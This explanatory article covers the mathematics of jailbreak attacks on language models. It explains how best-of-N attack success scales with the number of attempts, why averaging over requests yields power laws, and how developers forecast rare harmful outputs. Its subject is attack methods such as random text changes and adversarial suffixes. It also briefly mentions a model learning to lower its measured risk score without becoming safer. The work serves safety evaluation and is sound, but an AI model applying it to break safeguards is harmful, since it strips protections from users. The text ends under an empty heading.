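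Two of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published rates, 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, are enough to draw one such curve. Their negative logarithms are 0.89 and 0.25, so a hundredfold increase in attempts divides the value by about 3.6. That makes 100^b about 3.6, so b is about 0.28, and a is 0.89 × 3.6, or about 3.2. The paper's own fit used many points, so this curve is only an illustration, but it comes close to the other published rates.

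| Attempts | Curve through two points | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34% | 34% |
| 100 | 41% (used to draw the curve) | 41% |
| 250 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 62% | 63% |
| 7,200 | 76% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 78% (used to draw the curve) | 78% |
| 100,000 | 88% | not tested |

The attacker's returns diminish quickly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts on all the requests raised the cost of attacking Sonnet from $135 to $1,352 and the success rate by 15 percentage points. If the illustrative curve continued to hold, 95% success would take roughly 3 million attempts per request, and 99% would take about a billion.

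Hughes and colleagues fitted their curves by drawing a straight line on logarithmic axes. They spaced the points evenly on the logarithmic scale, so that the many measurements at large N would not dominate, and left out the first five. The exponent b was similar for many of the models, while the height of the line varied a great deal. Anil and colleagues had likewise found that ordinary safety training changed the height of their line but barely changed its slope. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted when it starts to produce harmful content, may do more. Hughes and colleagues reported that it changed the exponent a little compared with Llama 3, though the attack still succeeded on 52% of requests.

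The fit was not perfect. GPT-4o's line bent slightly downwards, so success rose faster than the law predicts. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off at large N, and the team attributes this to its own procedure. The attack stopped as soon as the automatic judge flagged an answer. If a human reviewer later rejected that answer, the request counted as unbroken, even though the attack had attempts left. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

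### The first forecasts

To test the law's predictions, Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and extended the line to the end of each run. The forecasts missed the final success rate by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio). On the six text models in the first table, success rose by an average of about 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. A tester who assumed no further change would have missed by that much, so the law had predictive value over a tenfold range of attempts.

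However, the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates, and underestimating is the more dangerous error for a developer. The team traces part of the problem to bootstrapping. If all 1,000 attempts at a request fail, the method has no success to draw and treats the per-attempt success rate as zero. But a request with a true rate of one in 5,000 has an 82% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts and an 86% chance of producing a harmful answer within 10,000.

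To correct this, Hughes and colleagues gave each surviving request a small success rate, drawn at random from a range between the lowest rate estimated for any broken request and a rate about 30 times lower. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On images, however, the new forecasts were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both of which the original method had forecast accurately.

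The forecast therefore depends heavily on a guess about the requests that have not yet failed, about which the first 1,000 attempts reveal little. Later methods make the guess more systematic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 samples, with a mean error of 1.66 points.

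### Easy and hard requests

Some requests are much harder to break than others, and they are largely the same ones on most models. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts before the first success, with unbroken requests tied for last. They then compared the rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8. Runs of GPT-4o mini with different random seeds gave 0.78 and 0.86, so the order changed only a little more between models than between runs of the same model. The exception was the model with circuit breaking, whose correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. The team takes this as a sign that circuit breaking offers a different kind of protection.

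The number of attempts needed was much less consistent than the ranking. For a single request, it often varied by a factor of a hundred or more across models and runs. Luck alone can produce a wide spread. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the first success comes within 5 attempts about 5% of the time and takes more than 300 attempts another 5% of the time.

Rankings show that the differences between requests are consistent, but not how large they are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of their size in *Depth, Not Breadth*, because they made 100 attempts at each of 100 HarmBench requests without stopping at the first success. On the open model Gemma 2 9B, 4.3% of all attempts succeeded. If every request had had that success rate, about 99 of the 100 would have produced at least one harmful answer, but only 62 did. On Llama 3.1 8B, 11.3% of attempts succeeded.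 If those successes had been spread evenly, every request would have produced a harmful answer, but 11 never did.

Prompt injection success rates are similarly uneven across scenarios. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 7% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 with reasoning on, an average of 14 successes per scenario, but had none in 17 scenarios.

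In the best-of-N runs, the number of attempts needed was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between easy and hard requests. This spread is enough to make the average success rate rise smoothly, whether each refusal fails abruptly or gradually.

### What the team claimed about the cause

Hughes and colleagues attribute the attack's success to randomness in both the changes to the request and the sampling of the answer. The particular changes seem to matter little. They found no significant relationship between the changes and the content of the request, and models that compared successful prompts with unsuccessful ones detected no differences.

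Altering the request in some way still matters, though. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts per request succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as 500 repeats of the original wording. The team hypothesizes that altering the request makes the model's answers more varied, so rare harmful answers turn up more often.

This account fits both pictures of how safety training fails. Suppose a request has a per-attempt success rate of 1%. Every variant might have a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, or one variant in a hundred might always get a harmful answer and the other 99 never. If the attacker draws a fresh variant for each attempt, both cases give the same ASR@N at every N, so they can't be distinguished from a best-of-N curve. Only tests on individual prompts can distinguish them. The team ran some of these tests by resampling successful prompts and by repeating the attack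 at temperature 0.

Hughes and colleagues concluded in their abstract that language models are "sensitive to seemingly innocuous changes to inputs", which sounds closer to the step-like picture. They did not claim that individual refusals weaken gradually. They suggested that the attack may eventually break any request, but said that someone would need to confirm this at much larger N.

They also did not explain why the curve should be a power law. They chose that formula because the points lay close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that other researchers had found the same relation when models repeatedly attempted math problems. That task involved no refusals to overcome, so the shape of the curve probably has a more general cause than the way safety training fails.

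## February 2025: how many fast exponentials average into a slow power law

The more general cause turned out to be averaging. In February 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* how the average across requests can follow a slow power law when the curve for each request falls exponentially. If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so each extra attempt multiplies the chance that the request is still unbroken by 1 − p. With p at 1%, that chance is only 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. Yet 22% of the requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

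The answer is that p differs enormously between requests.

### An example with locks

Suppose a thief faces 3,150 combination locks. Of these, 1,600 have one digit and 800 have two, and each further digit halves the number of locks, down to 50 with six digits. The thief tries random combinations on every lock and doesn't keep track of them. A one-digit lock has ten combinations, so p is 10%. For a six-digit lock, p is one in a million. On average, these numbers of locks are still closed after a given number of attempts at each:

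| Digits | Chance per attempt | Locks | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1% | 800 | 293 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 400 | 362 | 147 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 200 | 198 | 181 | 74 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100 | 100 | 99 | 90 |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All | | 3,150 | 1,003 | 477 | 214 |

Each row follows an exponential, barely changing at first and then falling sharply. But the total roughly halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. That is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5.

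The total falls slowly because it consists mostly of different locks at each stage. After 100 attempts, about two-thirds of the closed locks have two or three digits. After 10,000 attempts, all the closed locks have at least four digits. After N attempts, the thief has opened nearly all the locks with p well above 1/N and hardly any with p well below it. So the number still closed is roughly the number of locks with p below 1/N, and the slope of the curve depends on how quickly that number shrinks as N grows.

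### The general result

For a large collection of requests, the sum over groups becomes an integral:

average failure rate after N attempts = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, taken from p = 0 to p = 1.

Here f(p) is the density of requests at each value of p, so the integral averages the exponentials, weighting each by how common its value of p is.

In the simplest case, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so f(p) = 1. The integral of (1 − p)^N is then exactly 1/(N + 1), so the average failure rate is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. If every request had p = 50% instead, the failure rate would also be 50% after one attempt, but 0.2% after nine and roughly 1 in 10^30 after 99. A tester who made only one attempt per request could not distinguish these two collections.

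The slow decline comes almost entirely from the requests with p near zero. In the even spread, only a hundredth of the requests have p below 1%. Removing them lowers the failure rate after 1,000 attempts from about one in a thousand to about one in 23 million.

The general theorem therefore concerns only the behaviour of f(p) near zero. If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, for some positive constants C and b, then at large N

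average failure rate ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, and Γ(b) is simply a constant for a given b. The proof has three steps:

1. When N is large, requests with p far above 1/N contribute almost nothing, because (1 − p)^N is tiny for them. Only small values of p matter.
2. For small p, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), so the integral becomes that of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−pN).
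3. Writing u for pN takes a factor of N^(−b) out of the integral. What remains is C times the integral of u^(b−1)·e^(−u), which is the definition of Γ(b).

The even spread has b = 1 and C = 1, and Γ(1) = 1, so the theorem gives 1/N, which agrees with 1/(N + 1) at large N. When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are common and the failure rate falls more slowly than 1/N. It falls faster than 1/N when b is above 1, because very hard requests are scarce. The share of requests below a given p is about (C/b)·p^b. With b = 0.3, the share below one in ten thousand is about half the share below one in a thousand, as with the locks.

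Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If the average failure rate falls like A·N^(−b), the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). This requires mild conditions, such as the density not oscillating wildly near zero and no block of requests having p exactly zero. Such a block would make the curve level off, because no number of attempts would succeed on those requests.

The result holds for −log(ASR), the quantity Hughes and colleagues plotted, because −log(ASR) nearly equals the attack's failure rate once most requests have been broken. For models still far from that point, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% success, the theorem is only a rough guide to the measured slope.

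Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, had already derived a power law for repeated attempts by assuming that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Schaeffer's team then showed which feature of the difficulty distribution matters and looked for it in data on individual problems.

### The test on real attempts

The team used data from the attacks by Hughes and colleagues on 159 HarmBench requests and from *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues had language models attempt the same problems many times. The second dataset included 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by each of seven small open models from the Pythia family. In both datasets, the curve for each request or problem was exponential, but the averages for nearly all the models followed a power law.

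The method almost guaranteed the finding about individual curves. The team calculated each curve from the number of successes among the recorded attempts and ignored their order. When N is much smaller than the number of recorded attempts, this gives a nearly exponential curve whatever the data. The calculation would not have detected a model whose refusals weakened during the run. The reason to expect exponential curves is that the model starts afresh on each attempt, so p should not change.

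The distributions of p were more informative, because the calculation did not force them into a particular shape. They had long tails towards zero, and a curve that behaves like a power law near zero fitted them well. On most models, only about 1% to 10% of attempts succeeded, even on the easiest items. The team then calculated the exponent b both from the slope of the average curve and from the fitted distribution of p. The two values agreed closely for mathematics and less closely for jailbreaks.

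Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the jailbreak data were collected. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once an attempt succeeded, and they ran the attempts in batches of 60, so the attempts were not fully independent. Stopping early also makes p hard to estimate, because if a request is broken on the fifth attempt, p might be 20%, or it might be 2% and the attacker got lucky.

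The shape of the average curve cannot establish the cause without data on individual problems. Levi found that a rival model also fitted the curves for mathematics and coding. It assumes that every problem is equally hard but that successive attempts become less and less independent, so later ones add little. Zhang and colleagues found uneven success counts on Gemma 2 9B, which favour differences in difficulty as the explanation, at least for jailbreaks.

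The exact shape of the tail is much less certain than its existence. If a request survives 10,000 attempts, its p could be one in 20,000 or one in a billion, and the estimated number of requests at each value depends on the distribution assumed for the fit. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, including Schaeffer, later criticised the method the first paper used to fit these distributions. On simulated problems with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the method overestimated the number of hard ones. The team proposed a replacement as part of a forecasting method.

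Adding more requests would not remove the uncertainty. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) constructed two collections of tasks that produce exactly the same distribution of successes per task when a tester makes 64 attempts at each, so no number of tasks can tell them apart. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, p takes a finite number of values, all above zero. At large N, the first collection's failure rate falls as 1/(N + 1), while the second's falls exponentially. The converse theorem avoids this problem only because it assumes the curve is known all the way to infinity.

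This uncertainty matters more for extending a curve beyond the data than for explaining it within the measured range, where a wide spread of difficulty is enough to produce a slow decline.

### When the tail is missing

Llama 3 8B is a useful check because it was the only model in the jailbreak comparison whose average did not follow a power law. Its −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law would. The theorem predicts that such a model should lack a heavy tail of hard requests, and Schaeffer and colleagues found no such tail. The attack had broken every request within the permitted number of attempts.

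That account conflicts with the original report. Hughes and colleagues found a final success rate of 94% for this model and a curve that levelled off, which they attributed to human reviewers rejecting some of the judge's successes. Schaeffer's team probably used the judge's labels. If so, the curve bends down under the judge's labels but flattens after human review, and about ten of the 159 requests account for the difference. The tail always depends on the few hardest requests, so a few labelling errors can change its shape.

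*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds a theorem for distributions without a heavy tail. If, as p approaches zero, the density shrinks at least as fast as e^(−c/p^α), for positive constants c and α, the failure rate eventually falls faster than every power law. It can still fall more slowly than a single exponential. With α = 1, the theorem guarantees only a decline like an exponential in the square root of N.

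Grade-school mathematics provides a clearer case. Singh and Singh examined 10,000 attempts by Llama 3 70B at each of 127 problems. The model solved one problem in only 13 attempts and every other problem in more than 20% of attempts. Beyond about 50 attempts, almost all of the remaining average failure comes from that one problem, so the average curve is nearly that problem's exponential divided by 127.

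The average over any finite set of requests must eventually fall exponentially, provided that none has p of exactly zero. This happens once the attacker has broken the easier requests and only the hardest is likely to remain. The locks would reach that stage after about 500,000 attempts, when nearly all of those still closed have six digits. A power law measured on 159 requests can therefore hold only over a limited range of N, even if the wider population of requests has a perfect power-law tail.

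### What the exponent measures

ASR@N is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) points out that the success curve for a single problem is the cumulative distribution of the number of attempts needed. Averaging these curves over requests gives the cumulative distribution for a randomly chosen request. A plot of ASR@N therefore shows how difficulty, measured in attempts, varies across the benchmark.

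The locks show that such a chart reveals little about whether failure is gradual. A combination lock has a step-like boundary, since it opens for one number and stays shut for a number that differs by a single digit. Yet the thief's success rate rises along the same smooth curve that devices opening at random with probability p would produce. A best-of-N curve likewise doesn't distinguish a step-like boundary from random success among the variants of a single request.

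Suppose a developer makes every request ten times harder by dividing each p by ten. The distribution near zero keeps its exponent b, and only C changes, by a factor of 10^b. The line for the fitted law, a·N^(−b), moves up without changing its slope, and the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same result. The slope changes only if training makes some requests harder by a larger factor than others. To flatten the curve, a developer would have to make the tail heavier, for example by putting more effort into requests that are already hard to break, which could leave the easiest requests as weak as before.

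The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to the text attacks range from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. Ten times as many attempts reduce −log(ASR) by 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and by 68% for GPT-4o mini. So models seem to differ in the spread of difficulty as well as in their general level of resistance. Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, described the slope as similar for many models, which would suggest that the models differ mainly in their level of resistance.

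On the mathematics problems, the exponent rose with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) to 0.37 for the largest (12 billion). Extra attempts helped the larger models more because fewer problems were nearly impossible for them. No model was more likely to solve a given problem on a later attempt than on an earlier one.

The exponent b also depends on which requests are in the benchmark. Removing the ten hardest would make the curve fall faster without any change to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that heavy tails are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, neither too easy nor too hard. They also suggest that researchers may be more likely to notice and publish a clean power law than other curves. A developer who has measured b on one benchmark therefore can't assume it will hold for the requests real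 attackers make.

### An older warning from psychology

Psychologists had met the same problem decades earlier. In 1956, William Estes warned that the shape of an averaged learning curve doesn't determine the shape of the individual curves behind it. His warning mattered in a long dispute over the "power law of practice", the claim that performance at a task improves as a power of the amount of practice. The evidence for this law came largely from averaged data. In 2000, researchers fitted curves to each person's data separately and reported that exponentials fit better than power laws.

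Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, proved that averaging can account for the discrepancy. They assumed that each student's error rate falls as e^(−μt), where t is study time and μ is that student's learning rate. If the learning rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers, the average error rate is exactly

(1 + s·t)^(−a),

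where a and s set the shape and scale of the distribution. This is a power law in 1 + s·t. The average remains exactly exponential only if every student learns at the same rate.

Very different distributions of learning rates can produce almost the same average curve. Murre and Chessa compared a gamma distribution, an even spread and half of a bell curve, and all three averages soon came close to 1/t. In simulated experiments with 20 learning episodes, every student followed a perfect exponential, but once there were more than a few students, a power law fitted their average better than an exponential did.

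*Refining the Law of Practice* (2018) later described the power law as an artifact of averaging over people whose own improvement is closer to exponential. In most of the tasks it examined, an exponential that begins after a delay described improvement best, and averaging over people can easily hide that shape.

Psychologists had to find out what each student's curve looked like because students change with practice. But a model stays the same under repeated jailbreak attempts, so the exponential follows from the attempts being independent.

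Many-shot jailbreaking is closer to the psychologists' problem, because extra shots change the prompt and can change p. By the same mathematics, the negative log-likelihood that Anil and colleagues measured could fall exponentially on each question, at different rates, while the average across questions falls roughly as a power law.

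## 2025 to early 2026: forecasting failures before they are seen

Researchers can test a forecast without knowing why a curve has its shape. They fit the curve to a small part of the data, extend it, and compare it with the data they held back. The claim that jailbreak success is predictable therefore needs evidence separate from any explanation of the curve.

Several teams gathered such evidence in 2025 and early 2026 for two kinds of forecast. One predicts how success rises as an attacker repeats the same requests, a forecast Hughes and colleagues first tried in December 2024. The other predicts how risky the worst of many different queries will be, where a query is any prompt a user might send.

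### The riskiest query in 100,000

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 queries, sees no harmful answer, and expects 100,000 similar queries from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a forecasting method for this situation. It starts from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability measures how close a query comes to failure, even when no test answer is harmful.

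The forecast has five steps:

1. Measure p for every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. A p of one in a million gives −2.63, one in 10,000 gives −2.22, and 50% gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate S(ψ), the share of all queries that would score higher than ψ. With 1,000 queries, this is about 1 in 1,000 for the highest score and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
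4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to these ten points. The slope a is negative.
5. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

In terms of probabilities, the line means that −log p for the one-in-n query equals e^(b/a)·n^(1/a). This is also a power law, but it describes the most dangerous queries rather than an average.

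In an invented example, the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has a p of one in a million and the riskiest has a p of one in 10,000. For simplicity, the line is drawn through only these two points. Between them, −log p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line means assuming that −log p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | p that one query in this number exceeds |
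|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

If the developer samples one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, the chance of seeing anything harmful is at most about 0.2%. With 100,000 queries the chance is about 10%, because many small probabilities add up. Jones and colleagues found the same effect in their data. An attacker who sends enough queries can be almost certain to succeed, even if no single query works reliably.

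### Why the line should be straight

The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Averages of large samples tend towards a bell curve under fairly general conditions. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the highest value in a large sample, whose distribution tends towards one of three types. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance that the maximum is at most x is

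exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)),

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is high, e^(−(x−μ)/β) is a small number, and 1 − e^(−ε) is close to ε for small ε. The chance of exceeding x is therefore about e^(−(x−μ)/β). Its logarithm is −(x−μ)/β, a straight line in x, and the highest individual scores in the sample follow the same pattern.

The theorem doesn't determine which of the three types fits a given model. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power rises. Searching through more queries is also optimisation, so it might follow a similar rule. This is only an intuition, and the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

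The theory describes how p varies across queries. It does not require p to change gradually as someone edits a query, so a forecast could be accurate even if p jumps abruptly between similar prompts.

### How well the forecasts did

The main test covered 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract information about it. The team measured how likely two Claude models and their two base models were to reply with one particular harmful sentence. The team then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

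For comparison, the team used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries influence the forecast along with the few extreme ones. Log error is the gap between the forecast and the true value, measured in powers of ten.

| Result | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
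| Mean log error for the share of queries above a danger threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Mean log error for the chance of any harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

A log error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten of the truth. The method clearly beats the baseline, but a 50-fold error is large for a safety margin. A developer who forecasts a worst case of one in 10,000 might face one in 200. Larger test sets helped. For 10,000 queries, the mean log error was 2.2 with a test set of 100 and 1.3 with a test set of 1,000.

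The probability of one fixed sentence is also a poor measure of harm, as it was in the many-shot experiments. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a revealing keyword anywhere in each. The method's log error for the riskiest query was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no later query would be riskier than the worst one in the test set. The probabilities in this experiment were much larger, which probably accounts for part of the improvement. When p stayed below 50% in testing but exceeded it among the later queries, the method predicted this three times out of four.

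The method also worked without attackers. The team wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model it deploys, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The mean log error was 0.06, half the baseline's. However, answers to such questions may not reflect how a model behaves in practice.

### Cheaper measurements of rare harm

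Sampling thousands of answers to every query is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced the cost with importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

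If the original model gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million and the unsafe version gives it with probability 1%, each time the unsafe version gives it counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The average over all samples estimates p for the original model. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

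The team also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, from five small open models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 samples at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The prompts never changed, so many of them have a probability of failure that is above zero but not close to one. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues depend on such probabilities, because if every prompt always or never failed, a test set without failures would contain nothing to extrapolate.

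But p can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to make it a better attack. In one case, the estimated p on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%. An estimate for one wording may therefore be far off for another, so a forecast has to draw on many queries.

They then tested such a forecast on 7,725 rewritten requests. If F(τ) is the share of tested queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a p above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of the rewrites and reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. But they split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that forecasts work for new wordings of requests already in the sample, but not whether they work for new requests.

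### When the worst case is worse than forecast

Real user prompts were a harder test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations. It measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the larger misses, a forecast made from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

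They trace the errors to three sources. The first is chance in the ten highest scores. The second is that the method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as roughly a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is rarer than that on average. This tends to make the forecast too high, which may help explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. The third is curvature. The forecast is too low if high scores are more common than a straight line implies, and too high if they are less common.

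The third source is a rare kind of query that is missing from the test set by chance. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks optimised against that model. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, and no forecasting method can predict the attacks' scores from the ordinary prompts' scores if the two are unrelated.

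Their remedy was to fine-tune the model to reduce the gap between forecast and outcome, repeatedly dividing the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set. In the password game, this cut the squared error on passwords the model had not seen in training by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut the error by a factor of about three. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. They warn that a model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked longer answers and found no such leaks.

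### More attempts at the same requests

For repeated attempts, the simplest forecast extends a straight line on logarithmic axes. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a line come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and that some are noisier than others. The early part of the curve can also mislead. Suppose the share of unbroken requests after N attempts is

0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2.

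It falls from 100% after one attempt to 15% after ten. A line through these two points predicts 0.4% after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 2.6%, because the second term falls more slowly and dominates later. In their tests, straight-line forecasts often predicted success rates above 100%.

The alternative is to estimate how p varies across requests and calculate the curve from that. Requests that never succeed in testing make this difficult, as they did in the first best-of-N forecasts. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer and colleagues handled them by fitting a distribution in which the share of requests with p too low to measure matches the share that never succeeded. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method.

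Kazdan and colleagues, who found that this fit exaggerates the number of hard problems, replaced it with a Beta distribution,

f(p) ∝ p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1).

They fit α and β directly to the number of successes and attempts on each request, so 0 successes in 100 attempts is treated as evidence that p is small, not that it is zero. They also give each new attempt to the request with the fewest successes so far, since easy requests provide little information about the tail. On mathematics, programming and harmful requests, this method predicted success at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than either earlier method.

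### A worked forecast with SABER

Feng and colleagues developed a similar method, which they call SABER, and tested it on jailbreaks in early 2026. Near p = 0, the Beta distribution behaves like p^(α−1), so by the theorem of Schaeffer's team the failure rate of the attack eventually falls as N^(−α). The full approximation is

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)]·N^(−α).

If the tester already knows the success rate after n attempts, the constant in brackets is unnecessary:

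ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n)·(n/N)^α.

The tester needs only the measured failure rate and α. A larger α means success rises faster with more attempts. This follows from the paper's formula, although the paper states the opposite at one point.

One attack in the test randomly changes the text, as Hughes and colleagues did. For this attack on GPT-4.1 mini, the published fit has α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The first formula gives a failure rate of about 22.8% after 100 attempts. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the failure rate by 0.1^0.37, or 0.43, which leaves 9.7%, so the forecast for ASR@1000 is about 90.3%. SABER's own forecasts, from five trials with 100 attempts per request, averaged 89.4%, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

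A baseline that used each request's observed success rate as its true p predicted only 77.2%, because it set p to zero for every request with no successes in 100 attempts.

Feng and colleagues repeated this comparison for three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 HarmBench requests. SABER predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one case it predicted that 95% success would take 466 attempts; the actual number was 484.

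These are good results over a tenfold range, but an error measured in percentage points can look small when the rate is near 100%. In the worked case, an error of about three points meant predicting that 10.6% of requests would remain unbroken when only 7.4% did. SABER's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in 9 of the 12 combinations. It assumes that no request has a p of exactly zero, so every forecast eventually reaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests is unbreakable, so success levels off at 1 − π. However, 100 attempts per request are too few to estimate π. In a later 2026 comparison, the Beta law extrapolated less well.

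### When the weaker attack overtakes

An attack that looks weaker on one attempt can be the stronger one after many. Feng and colleagues compared the random text changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes that break refusals. On GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Their fitted distributions give roughly these success rates:

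| Attempts | ADV-LLM | Random text changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

The fits also suggest why. For ADV-LLM, α is 0.16 and β is 0.44, and a Beta distribution with both values below 1 is concentrated near 0 and 1. The attack succeeds on some requests almost every time and on others almost never, so repeating it adds little. The random changes rarely succeed on the first attempt, but they leave fewer requests with a success probability near zero.

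Comparisons between models can have the same problem. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests after 1,000 samples each. A developer who used a few samples to choose the safer model would have chosen the one more vulnerable to a persistent attacker.

Forecasts can help testers avoid this mistake. Jones and colleagues used theirs to predict which use of a fixed budget would find a more dangerous query: many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%.

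### The same-distribution assumption

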